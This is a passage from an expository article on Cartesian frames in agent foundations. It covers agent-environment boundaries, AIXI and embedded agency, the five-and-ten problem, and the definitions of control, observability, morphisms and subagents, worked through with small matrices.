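# Cartesian frames and agent boundaries: separating an agent from its environment in a world model

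## Why an agent has to be marked off from its world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks among options: a person, a firm, a chess program. Everything else is its environment. Most theories take this division for granted and focus on which option is best. The theory of Cartesian frames is about the division itself. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) presents it as a way to add a first-person view, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person list of all the ways the world could be. A frame is one way of representing the possibilities on that list as the joint result of an agent's contribution and an environment's contribution, and many frames can be defined over the same list. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

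### The agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter's cybernetic model, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), is a clear example of the usual division between agent and environment. It represents the agent as one Turing machine, p, and the environment as another, q. (A Turing machine is the standard abstract computer, a program that reads and writes symbols on a tape.) Two shared tapes connect the machines. In cycle k, p writes an action yₖ on one tape, q reads it and writes a perception xₖ on the other, and p reads that before cycle k+1 begins. Each machine also has a private work tape, which the other cannot access, for what Hutter calls its "secrets".

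So far, the agent and environment differ only in their labels, a symmetry Hutter notes. Reward breaks this symmetry. Hutter splits each perception into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward rₖ, and defines the best policy as the one that maximizes the total reward r₁ + … + rₘ over a lifetime of m cycles. If q is known and the sets of actions and perceptions are finite, a finite search can find the best policy.

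AIXI, Hutter's idealized learning agent, covers the case where the agent does not know q. It considers every program that could be producing its perceptions and gives each one that fits the history so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighted mixture. No computer could run AIXI, but Hutter offers it as a definition of what an ideal agent would do.

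What can't happen in such a model? Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, has two examples. Someone who eats a psychedelic mushroom gets more than strange perceptions, because the mushroom alters the thinking itself. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops thinking altogether. The two-machine model has no room for either event, since q has no way to write on p's work tape. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", and repeat a common comparison with a person at a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. (Hutter's 2003 article does speak of an agent "embedded" in its environment, but there the word means only that the two exchange signals.)

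### The agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI *dualistic*, meaning that they are made of one kind of stuff and their environment of another. This is almost literally true of AIXI, because it is uncomputable and every environment it considers is computable, so none of those environments could contain it.

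Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these differences are hard to separate. For example, Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than Emmy might contain other copies of her, making it unclear which channel is hers.

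The shared parts matter most for the problem of boundaries. Hutter's diagram has separate boxes for the agent and the environment, but a model of Emmy's world is a single box of atoms, none of them labeled as hers. Given only such a model, we need a mathematical object that picks out the agent and leaves the rest as environment. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant complains that traditional models of agency avoid this problem by taking agent and environment as primitives. He adds that they also start from one particular way of dividing the world into variables and provide no way to switch to another.

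Placing the agent inside the world still leaves the question of which part of the world is the agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is a collection of bits on the environment's tape, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton inside the environment's state space, which the environment's ordinary dynamics simulate. The size of the automaton's internal state space limits what it can remember and compute, so the agent is smaller than its world. The modeler still has to choose which region of the world is the automaton.

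*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem through the agent's beliefs. Its agents form hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own policy and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions as well as their perceptions. This departs from AIXI and lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The hypotheses no longer separate the agent from its environment, but the format of the data still does, because the agent receives its history as a sequence of actions and perceptions and knows which are which. In the closely related agent that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, actions occupy the odd positions in the sequence and perceptions the even ones.

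Engineers also draw the line by hand. They commonly count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, since the learning program cannot change them at will. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that value functions, the standard measure of how much reward to expect from a situation, depend on where the designer puts the boundary.

### Why choosing needs a division

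The definition of "agent" matters in decision theory. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) observe in *Cartesian Frames* that most formal work on practical rationality evaluates acts, and so takes the set of acts as given. The theorist looks for the action a that maximizes f(a), the value of what a would lead to. Alexei has such an f because his game is a function of his actions. Emmy has only an environment, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. Since she will take exactly one action, it is not obvious what "the result of the other action" refers to.

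Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. They write the situation as two short programs that can refer to each other's source code. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if the agent takes 10 it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Surprisingly, given enough time, the search finds such a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

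In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10 it gets 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. P would then be true, because the agent does get 5, and the half about the 10 holds because the agent never takes the 10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem (1955) states that whenever one can prove "a proof of P would make P true", one can prove P outright. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5 instead of the 10. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes P true.

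Using probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 assigns zero probability to taking the 10, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected payoff of the 10. It could act at random often enough to learn what each bill pays. Demski and Garrabrant grant that this works in many cases, but it teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an employer who can read the guard's character would never hire someone who steals routinely.

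The five-and-ten problem puzzles nobody who looks at it from outside, because they can try one agent program, see that it takes the 5, and try another. But Demski and Garrabrant note that swapping programs requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work!" Garrabrant (2022) later made the point more generally in *Boundaries vs Frames*, describing the main problem of decision theory as working out how to think of the world as a function of one's actions, and arguing that dividing the world into agent and environment does this. I would not read that as a solution to the five-and-ten problem.

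Dividing the agent from its environment determines what the agent would have to know, although an agent inside the world cannot observe the function that an outsider has written down.

### Three switches

A very small world makes the vocabulary concrete. It contains three switches, each on or off, and nothing else.

The *object space*, R, is the set of basic things in a model, here R = {r₁, r₂, r₃}. In larger models the objects might be atoms or the cells of a grid, and Garrabrant leaves open whether a cell at two moments is one object or two. The *state space*, S, is the set of all ways to assign a state to each object. Here each object is either on (1) or off (0), so S has eight members, from 000 to 111.

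A *world* is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail, and W is the set of worlds. At full detail, the worlds here are the eight states. Someone who cares only about how many switches are on can use a coarser W with four members, in which 100 and 010 are the same world.

A *partition* sorts a set into groups so that each member belongs to exactly one group. It matters which set is being sorted. Splitting R into {r₁} and {r₂, r₃} is a partition of objects, while sorting the eight worlds by whether r₁ is on is a partition of worlds, into two groups of four.

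The *product* of two sets, A × E, is the set of all pairs with one member from each. If the agent is r₁, its state space is A = {0, 1}, the other two switches have the state space E = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and every pair fixes exactly one state of the whole. For example, 1 together with 01 gives 101. So S = A × E, and the number of states in S is the product 2 × 4 = 8, even though the number of switches is the sum 1 + 2 = 3. Many sets cannot be split this way. If a rule excludes 111, seven states remain, and because seven is prime, they cannot be matched one for one with the pairs from two sets that each have more than one member.

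The product makes it possible to answer "what if?" questions. Suppose the actual world is 001 and the agent considers turning r₁ on. Without a division between agent and environment, "the world where r₁ is on" could be 100, 101, 110 or 111. Under the product it is 101, because the environment's state stays at 01 and only the agent's changes. Fixing any member of E gives a function from the agent's options to worlds, which Emmy lacked.

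Meulemans and colleagues' agents need only a partition of worlds by action, not a separate E. They judge an action by how well they would expect things to go if they learned they had taken it, so to evaluate turning r₁ on, they average over all four worlds where it is on, weighted by probability. When an agent is certain it will leave r₁ off, this average requires dividing by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem.

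Copies of an agent make it harder to choose where to divide the agent from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though it controlled both. Let r₃ be a copy of r₁, wired so that the two always match. This leaves four possible worlds: 000, 010, 101 and 111. If the agent is r₁ alone, turning it on in 000 while r₃ stays off leads to 100, which is not one of the four. If the agent is r₁ and r₃ together, it has two options, the environment r₂ has two states, and the four combinations match the four worlds exactly. Treating r₁ as controlling only itself would require putting back the worlds that the wiring excludes.

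One way to mark off an agent is to group objects, listing the members of R that are inside the agent and leaving the others outside. This is written R = a ⊔ e, where ⊔ joins two sets with no member in common. The other way is to factor states, treating the state of the whole as the joint result of an agent's state and an environment's state, S = A × E. Cartesian frames loosen this by allowing any function from pairs of agent and environment states to worlds. Garrabrant calls the first approach "boundaries" and the second "frames"; Andrew Critch, then writing his own series on boundaries, proposed "partition" and "factorization" in a reply, and Garrabrant agreed. The worry about grouping objects is that someone must first split the world into objects, and that split may already largely identify the agent.

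## Cartesian frames: options, environments and resulting worlds

The three switches factor as S = A × E because each pair of an agent state and an environment state gives a different state of the whole. A Cartesian frame also has such pairs, but different pairs can give the same world.

A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of possibilities for the environment, and the dot is a function that takes an option a and a possibility e and returns a world, a · e. There are no other conditions, so different pairs (a, e) may lead to the same world, and some worlds in W may not result from any pair. The frame's *image* is the set of worlds that result from at least one pair.

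When A and E are finite, a frame is a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment possibility and a world in each cell. If the agent is switch r₁, and W has all eight worlds, the matrix is:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| off | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |

Every world appears exactly once, so this frame is also a state factorization. Now bring back the rule that excludes 111. The seven remaining worlds do not factor, but they still have frames. Suppose a fuse enforces the rule by keeping r₁ off whenever the other two switches are on:

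| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| try to turn on | 100 | 101 | 110 | 011 |
| leave off | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |

All seven worlds appear, and 011 appears twice, in both entries of the last column. The agent's choice therefore makes no difference in that column, and someone who learns only that the world is 011 cannot tell which option the agent took.

### What the rows and columns stand for

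The row label had to change from "on" to "try to turn on" because a member of A doesn't have to be a visible fact about the world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the members of A as "possible ways the agent can choose to be", rather than as actions or outputs. An option can be a single movement, or a plan that covers every situation the agent might meet in a year. This means there is no need to decide, for example, whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. The agent also doesn't have to be an object that persists through time, with fixed input and output channels like the tapes in Hutter's model.

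Each column is a function from options to worlds, so the set E can represent the agent's uncertainty about which world would result from each option.

W comes first, and a frame is a perspective laid on top of it. The eight switch worlds have another frame in which r₂ is the agent, and another in which r₁ and r₃ choose together, and the theory does not single out one of them as correct. (*Frame* has a different meaning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), where it covers all the commitments an observer makes before calling something an agent, such as what counts as pursuing a goal.)

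Garrabrant and colleagues introduce frames to philosophers as a generalization of the decision matrix, and their first illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a second one that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The matrix has two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for a full or an empty opaque box. Two of the four cells are worlds in which the predictor was wrong.

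One could also represent a predictor that never errs with a single-column frame, in which taking one box leads to the million and taking both leads to the thousand. The definition of a frame allows either matrix, and much of the argument over Newcomb's problem is about which one the agent faces. Neither matrix fits a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, because frames contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave a probability measure over environments and a theory of utility to future work, and expect utility to be easier to add. For now a frame represents what an agent could do, but not what it will or ought to do.

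The matrix also represents the agent as free to choose any row, whichever column is actual. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Rohin Shah points out in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary that a frame therefore does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. If the laws and the starting conditions fix everything that happens, there is only one world, so the matrix has one cell. Adding more cells requires a judgment about what would have happened if things had been different.

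This limits what frames can do for the five-and-ten problem. The problem has a simple frame with two rows and one column, with five dollars in one cell and ten in the other. But the agent program has no sound way to fill in both cells. A frame describes the choices of a part of the world that someone has already decided to model as an agent, so Shah warns readers not to expect a result that locates agents inside a neural network.

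### Swapping sides and deleting duplicates

Garrabrant and colleagues note that Cartesian frames are exactly what mathematicians already called *Chu spaces*, which generalize matrices, algebras and partially ordered sets. The new name reflects an interpretation in terms of agency, and the existing mathematics of Chu spaces provides ways to compare and transform frames.

One of these is the *dual*, which swaps agent and environment. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e, so the rows of the matrix become columns. Hutter's two machines had a similar symmetry until he gave one a reward to maximize. A frame has no reward, so the symmetry remains, and every definition that applies to the agent has a counterpart for the environment.

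Another is a map between frames, or *morphism*. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) consists of two functions that run in opposite directions. The first, g, turns each option of C into an option of D. The second, h, turns each environment possibility of D into one of C. They must agree on the resulting world:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and f in F.

Shah describes this as an interface through which C's agent can stand in for D's. If such a morphism exists, D's agent is in one sense at least as strong as C's, because it has a matching option for every option C's agent has.

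The third tool removes clutter. Suppose W records only how many of the three switches are on. With r₁ as the agent, and without the fuse, the matrix becomes:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two middle columns are now identical, so we can remove one. Rows can repeat too. If the agent could flip its switch with either hand, and W did not distinguish between them, there would be two identical rows for "on". Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their matrices are the same after we remove all duplicate rows and columns, ignoring the labels and order of those that remain.

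Under this equivalence, two options count as different only if they lead to different worlds in at least one column. The number of options an agent has is therefore defined only once W is fixed. For example, the agent has more options if W includes hands as well as switches than if it includes only switches.

### What an agent can control

A *property* of the world is a set S of worlds. "Woolly mammoths exist", for instance, is the set of all worlds with mammoths in them. An agent's power over S depends on the rows of its matrix:

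- S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S. In symbols, there is an a in A such that a · e ∈ S for every e in E.
- S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S, so that a · e ∉ S for every e in E.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In the frame with the fuse, the agent can prevent "r₁ is on" by leaving the switch off. The agent cannot ensure "r₁ is on", because the fuse might hold the switch down, so the property is not controllable. Ensuring S means guaranteeing S even if the agent knows nothing about the environment.

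An agent that can ensure S can also ensure anything that S implies. For example, an agent that can ensure that mammoths exist can also ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant contrasts this with the usual models, which separate an agent's immediate motor output from everything else it can bring about. In a Cartesian frame, a distant consequence is as controllable as a hand movement, provided the environment cannot interfere.

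S is controllable only if the matrix has two rows with no world in common, since one must lie entirely inside S and the other entirely outside it. Shah gives an example of a matrix without such a pair. The atmosphere either traps sunlight or does not, and the ice sheets either melt or do not. The world is Hot if both happen, Neutral if exactly one does, and Cool if neither does.

| | ice melts | ice stays |
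|---|---|---|
| traps sunlight | Hot | Neutral |
| lets it out | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is Neutral or Hot by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent Hot by letting sunlight out. But it controls nothing, because Neutral is in both rows.

Shah picked the atmosphere because nobody would think of it as an agent, but its lack of control here comes from what W records. If W recorded the sunlight and the ice separately, the four cells would hold four different worlds, and the atmosphere would control whether it traps sunlight. The definitions apply to any matrix, so having control in this sense is no evidence of a mind.

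The two sides are symmetric, so the environment can also ensure or prevent properties. Garrabrant (2020) notes in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that the environment can never prevent what the agent can ensure. If the environment could, a row entirely inside S would cross a column entirely outside S, and the world in the shared cell would be both in S and not in S.

### What an agent can observe

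In Hutter's model, an observation is a symbol that arrives on a tape. A frame has no tape, so observation has to be defined through the structure of the agent's options. Informally, an agent observes whether it is raining if it can make its behavior depend on the rain.

Take a property S and any two options, a₀ and a₁. The conditional policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁" is an option a that satisfies two conditions for every e in E:

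- if a · e ∈ S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e ∉ S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

S is *observable* if, for every choice of a₀ and a₁, the agent's options include such an a. The properties W, which is true in all worlds, and the empty set, which is true in none, are observable in every frame because a choice that depends on either one always selects the same option.

If S and T are observable, so are "not S", "S and T" and "S or T". For "S or T", take any options a₀ and a₁. Because S is observable, some option a₂ does a₀ if S holds and a₁ otherwise. Because T is observable, some option a₃ does a₀ if T holds and a₂ otherwise. So a₃ does a₀ whenever S or T holds, and a₁ otherwise. Observables therefore include what follows from the agent's evidence as well as the evidence itself, whereas sense data have a special status in most models of agents.

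### The umbrella, with and without a forecast

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates these definitions with an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The weather is rain or sun, so there are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella and rain), us (umbrella and sun), nr (no umbrella and rain) and ns (no umbrella and sun). In the first version, the agent knows nothing about the weather when it chooses.

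| C₁ | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

- Controllable: {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, which are "the agent has an umbrella" and "the agent has no umbrella".
- Observable: only the empty set and W.

Seven properties are ensurable: the two controllable ones, the four sets of three worlds, and W. Rain is not observable, because no row has ur under rain and ns under sun, as the policy "take the umbrella if it rains and otherwise leave it" would require.

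In the second version, the agent sees the weather before choosing. The columns stay the same, but there are two more rows.

| C₂ | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella exactly when it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella exactly when it is sunny | nr | us |

- Controllable: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}.
- Observable: the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W.

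The agent now observes whether it is raining, because joining the rain cell of any row to the sun cell of any other always gives a row already in the matrix. It also now controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

For Garrabrant, part of the point of the framework is that neither the first two rows nor the last two are more basic. We naturally read the first two as basic options and the last two as policies built from them, but we could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always carrying an umbrella would then be the policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny.

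A morphism from C₁ to C₂ makes the comparison precise. It maps "umbrella" to "umbrella", "no umbrella" to "no umbrella", and each weather state to itself. If there is a morphism from C to D, everything ensurable in C is also ensurable in D. To see why, suppose row a of C lies inside S. Every world in row g(a) of D has the form g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), so it is also in row a of C and therefore in S. The property {ur, ns} is ensurable in C₂ but not in C₁, so there is no morphism from C₂ to C₁.

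In an October 2020 talk, Garrabrant also built C₂ from two smaller frames. In one, it always rains and the agent chooses between ur and nr. In the other, it is always sunny and the agent chooses between us and ns. In the combined frame, the environment determines which situation the agent is in, and the agent must have a choice ready for each. Two choices for each situation make four pairs, which are the four rows of C₂.

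*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* uses this construction to give a second definition of observability and proves it equivalent to the first. Under this definition, S is observable exactly when the frame is biextensionally equivalent to two frames joined in this way, one with all its worlds inside S and the other with all its worlds outside S. An agent that observes whether it rains therefore amounts to two agents, one for rainy worlds and one for sunny worlds.

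### The meteor

In the third version, a meteor may also strike the earth before the agent exists, in which case the question of an umbrella never comes up. This possibility adds one world, m, and one column.

| C₃ | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella exactly when it rains | ur | ns | m |
| umbrella exactly when it is sunny | nr | us | m |

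- Controllable: nothing.
- Observable: {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m} and every union of these, including the empty set and W, which makes eight properties in all.

The agent loses all four of its controllables because every row contains m, so no two rows are disjoint. It can still ensure some properties, such as {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, the agent has an umbrella". Choosing the first row guarantees this.

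{m} is observable even though that world has no agent to observe anything. All four rows are the same in the meteor column, so every conditional policy about the meteor is already one of the agent's options.

Garrabrant offers two ways to soften the result. One is to count ensurable properties, rather than controllable ones, as the agent's outputs. The other is to assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the third column and restores C₂ with its four controllables. The second seems closer to how people think about their own plans, but someone has to decide which columns to ignore. The definition doesn't help with this because it quantifies over every column alike, so a meteor with a one-in-a-billion chance of striking removes as much control as a likely one. A probability measure over E could be used to define controlling something almost certainly. Without one, whether an agent controls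 anything can depend on which unlikely disasters the modeler included.

### Why no property is both

In all three umbrella frames, no property is both controllable and observable. The same is true of every frame with at least one column. The two-step proof begins with a lemma about columns.

**Lemma.** If S is observable, then each column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

Suppose some column e were mixed, so that a₁ · e is in S and a₀ · e is not. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a for the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". If a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no column can be mixed. Shah compares the impossible policy, which would make S true exactly when S is false, to the sentence "this sentence is false".

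**Theorem.** If E is not empty, no property is both controllable and observable.

If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside. Every column crosses both rows, so it is mixed. By the lemma, S is not observable.

The condition on E excludes matrices with rows but no columns. In such a matrix, every statement about "all columns" is vacuously true, so every property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant later showed that, up to biextensional equivalence, this is the only case in which a property can be both.

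The lemma also implies that if S is both ensurable and observable, it is inevitable, meaning that every world in the matrix is in S whatever the agent does. Since S is ensurable, some row lies entirely inside S, so each column has at least one world in S. By the lemma, each column then lies entirely inside S.

The converse of the lemma is false. In C₁, each column is either all rain or all sun, so the environment alone determines the weather, but the agent does not observe it because it lacks the rows for the conditional policies. So S is observable only if the environment alone determines whether S holds and the agent has an option for every conditional policy.

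### All-powerful and blind, powerless and all-seeing

Two extreme frames over the same four umbrella worlds show how much this notion of observing differs from the ordinary one. The first has a single row, for a bystander whose environment determines both the weather and the umbrella.

| C₄ | ur | us | nr | ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stand by | ur | us | nr | ns |

The second has a single column, for an agent that chooses the weather along with the umbrella.

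| C₅ | the only environment |
|---|---|
| choose ur | ur |
| choose us | us |
| choose nr | nr |
| choose ns | ns |

The set W of four worlds has sixteen subsets, each of which is a property. The bystander in C₄ observes all sixteen properties and controls none. The agent in C₅, the dual of C₄, observes only the empty set and W, and controls the other fourteen.

The bystander counts as observing everything and the all-powerful agent does not, which may seem backwards. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains that the theory is about choices, so the nearest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. The bystander can condition on anything because it has only one option, so "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁" always means taking that option. The agent in C₅ cannot condition on rain because its choice determines the weather. If it could, it could choose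 sun whenever it rained, which is a contradiction.

This answer is consistent, but it means that observability doesn't measure what an agent knows. A prisoner with exactly one option "observes" the contents of every sealed envelope in the building. Observability can also rise or fall as an agent gains options. An agent stuck with its umbrella, whose matrix is the first row of C₂ alone, observes everything. If it gains the option "no umbrella", the frame becomes C₁, and the agent observes only the two trivial properties. If it also gains "umbrella exactly when it rains", rain is still not observable, even though the agent can now carry its umbrella in the rain and leave it at home in the sun. Rain becomes observable only when the agent can also carry the umbrella exactly when it is sunny.

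Shah calls the criterion "very black-or-white", since an agent fails it if even one policy is missing. Most real agents would fail it for most of what they see. For example, a person who can hear a fire alarm does not observe it in this sense if she could never bring herself to walk toward the fire when it rings and away when it is silent.

### A hint of time

A frame does not specify when anything happens. Its options may be momentary states or year-long plans, and its worlds may be snapshots or whole histories. The theorem may still suggest that what an agent observes comes before what it controls, since the agent's choice can affect only what it controls.

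Garrabrant explains the aim of this by comparing it to game theory. The *extensive form* of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at the time. The *normal form* is a matrix of complete strategies and their outcomes, without any explicit order of moves. Converting the tree to the matrix is routine, and Garrabrant wants to get from the matrix to the tree.

His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the only possible offers are six dollars and three dollars, the responder has four strategies: accept both, reject both, accept only the six or accept only the three. If the responder is the agent and the worlds record the offer and the reply, the matrix is C₂ with the two offers in place of the weather and the reply in place of the umbrella. Without the labels, one can still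 tell that the responder sees the offer before replying, because the responder has a row for every combination of replies to the two offers.

In his work on causality, Judea Pearl similarly infers a diagram of causes from a table of joint probabilities. Garrabrant sees frames as the corresponding starting point for agency, from which to derive control, observation and time. Unlike Pearl, who starts with a given list of variables, Garrabrant wants to derive the variables as well.

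A single frame divides time into before and after only once. If its options are plans for a whole year, its observables are the facts the agent could condition on from the first day, so they exclude anything it learns in March. Shah illustrates this with a chess game in which Alice plays white against Bob. Alice has seen Bob's first move when she makes her second, but his move is not observable in the frame for her whole game, because her plans include her own first move, which cannot depend on his. To represent what she knows by her second move, we have to treat her first move as part of the environment instead of the agent.

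## Moving the line between agent and environment

Alice's first move belongs to the agent at the start of the chess game, but to the environment by the time she makes her second. The line between agent and environment has moved, while the set of possible games, W, is the same. We can therefore compare any two frames over the same W, even if the line falls in different places.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant derives inputs and outputs from the matrix partly to make them "less dependent on exactly how one draws the Cartesian boundary". That requires exact rules for moving the boundary.

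### Copying another agent's options

To show how frames can be compared, Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. Rain makes the seaside road slow and hides the view, while clouds only hide the view. Each world is a number representing how much she likes the outcome.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

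Then she discovers a country road with a nice view, which is as fast as the highway in any weather.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the first frame to the second. Its function on options, g, sends each road to the road of the same name, and its backward function on environments, h, sends each kind of weather to the weather of the same name. For example, the seaside road in the rain gives 1 in both matrices. The second driver can copy anything the first can do. There is no morphism in the other direction, because it would have to send the country road to a row of sixes, which the first matrix doesn't have.

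The option g(a) is a copy of a only in the environments that h reaches. For each environment f of the second agent, g(a) must do in f what a does in h(f), but h may skip some of the first agent's environments. Suppose the driver finds no new road but hears a reliable forecast that rules out rain. Her options stay the same, but her new matrix lacks the rain column, so she has fewer possible environments to deal with. There is again a morphism from the original matrix to the new one.

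Garrabrant's example in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* is a student deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers, which would have guaranteed an A+, but she has since decided not to cheat. She was stronger yesterday because she had more options. She would also be stronger today if she knew that her teacher was demanding, because she would face fewer possible environments. There is a morphism from her present frame to each of these stronger frames, but there is none between the two stronger frames in either direction.

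These two kinds of strength can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a handshake happens only if both sides offer a hand.

| | environment offers | environment holds back |
|---|---|---|
| agent offers | handshake | nothing |
| agent holds back | nothing | nothing |

A frame with a single cell, "nothing", has a morphism to the larger matrix above, because that matrix contains a row where nothing happens. The larger matrix also has a morphism to the single cell, which amounts to a promise that the environment won't shake hands. Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other, although only the agent in the larger matrix could ever shake hands. Garrabrant uses the example to show that his gloss on morphisms conflates two notions.

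*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* proves that a morphism from C to D exists exactly when deleting columns from C and rows from D can produce the same matrix, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. Given a morphism (g, h), this shared matrix has C's options as rows and D's environments as columns, and the cell for option a and environment f contains the common value a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f. Its columns all appear in C, and its rows all appear in D. The deleted columns represent promises from the environment, and the deleted rows represent options that only D's agent has.

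For small matrices, one can often find a morphism by inspection. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method and conjectures that deciding whether a morphism exists may be NP-complete, which would mean that no known method solves it quickly for large matrices.

### Agents within agents

A morphism compares what two agents can do, but it doesn't make one part of the other. Garrabrant and colleagues want to describe a personal assistant as a subagent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

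The definition has two stages. First, a player and the rest of her team jointly determine what the team does. Then the team's action and the team's environment jointly determine the world.

Let D = (B, Z, ⋆) be the team's frame over W, so that B is the set of team options and Z is the set of possibilities for the team's environment. Let M = (X, Y, ⋄) be a second frame, whose "worlds" are the members of B. The player chooses x, her teammates supply y, and x ⋄ y is the resulting team option. Combining the stages gives a frame for the player alone:

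D°(M) = (X, Y × Z, •), where x • (y, z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋆ z.

A frame C is a *subagent* of D, written C ◁ D, if C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(M) for some frame M over B. This means that C's agent plays a game whose outcome is D's choice, and C's environment contains the other players in that game and D's environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the currying definition, after the technique of turning a two-input function into a one-input function that returns another function.

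The subagent relation is transitive. If the assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the department is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is a subagent of the corporation.

**Additive subagents** have fewer options and the same environment. In this case M has only one column, so nobody else affects which option is chosen. Up to duplicates, C is D with some rows deleted, written C ◁₊ D. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, as if she had committed to avoiding the country road.

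The definition does not require a promise. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant imagines Rebecca at a chessboard, thinking about openings, though she could also eat lunch off the board. If she is too absorbed to consider lunch, her frame is an additive subagent of the frame that includes both activities, even though she never decided against eating.

**Multiplicative subagents**, written C ◁× D, are members of a team. Here M reaches every option in B, so every team option results from some choice by the player and some contribution from the others. Equivalently, a single function f: X × Y × Z → W gives both frames, up to duplicates. The team's frame takes X × Y as the agent and Z as the environment, while the player's frame takes X as the agent and Y × Z as the environment.

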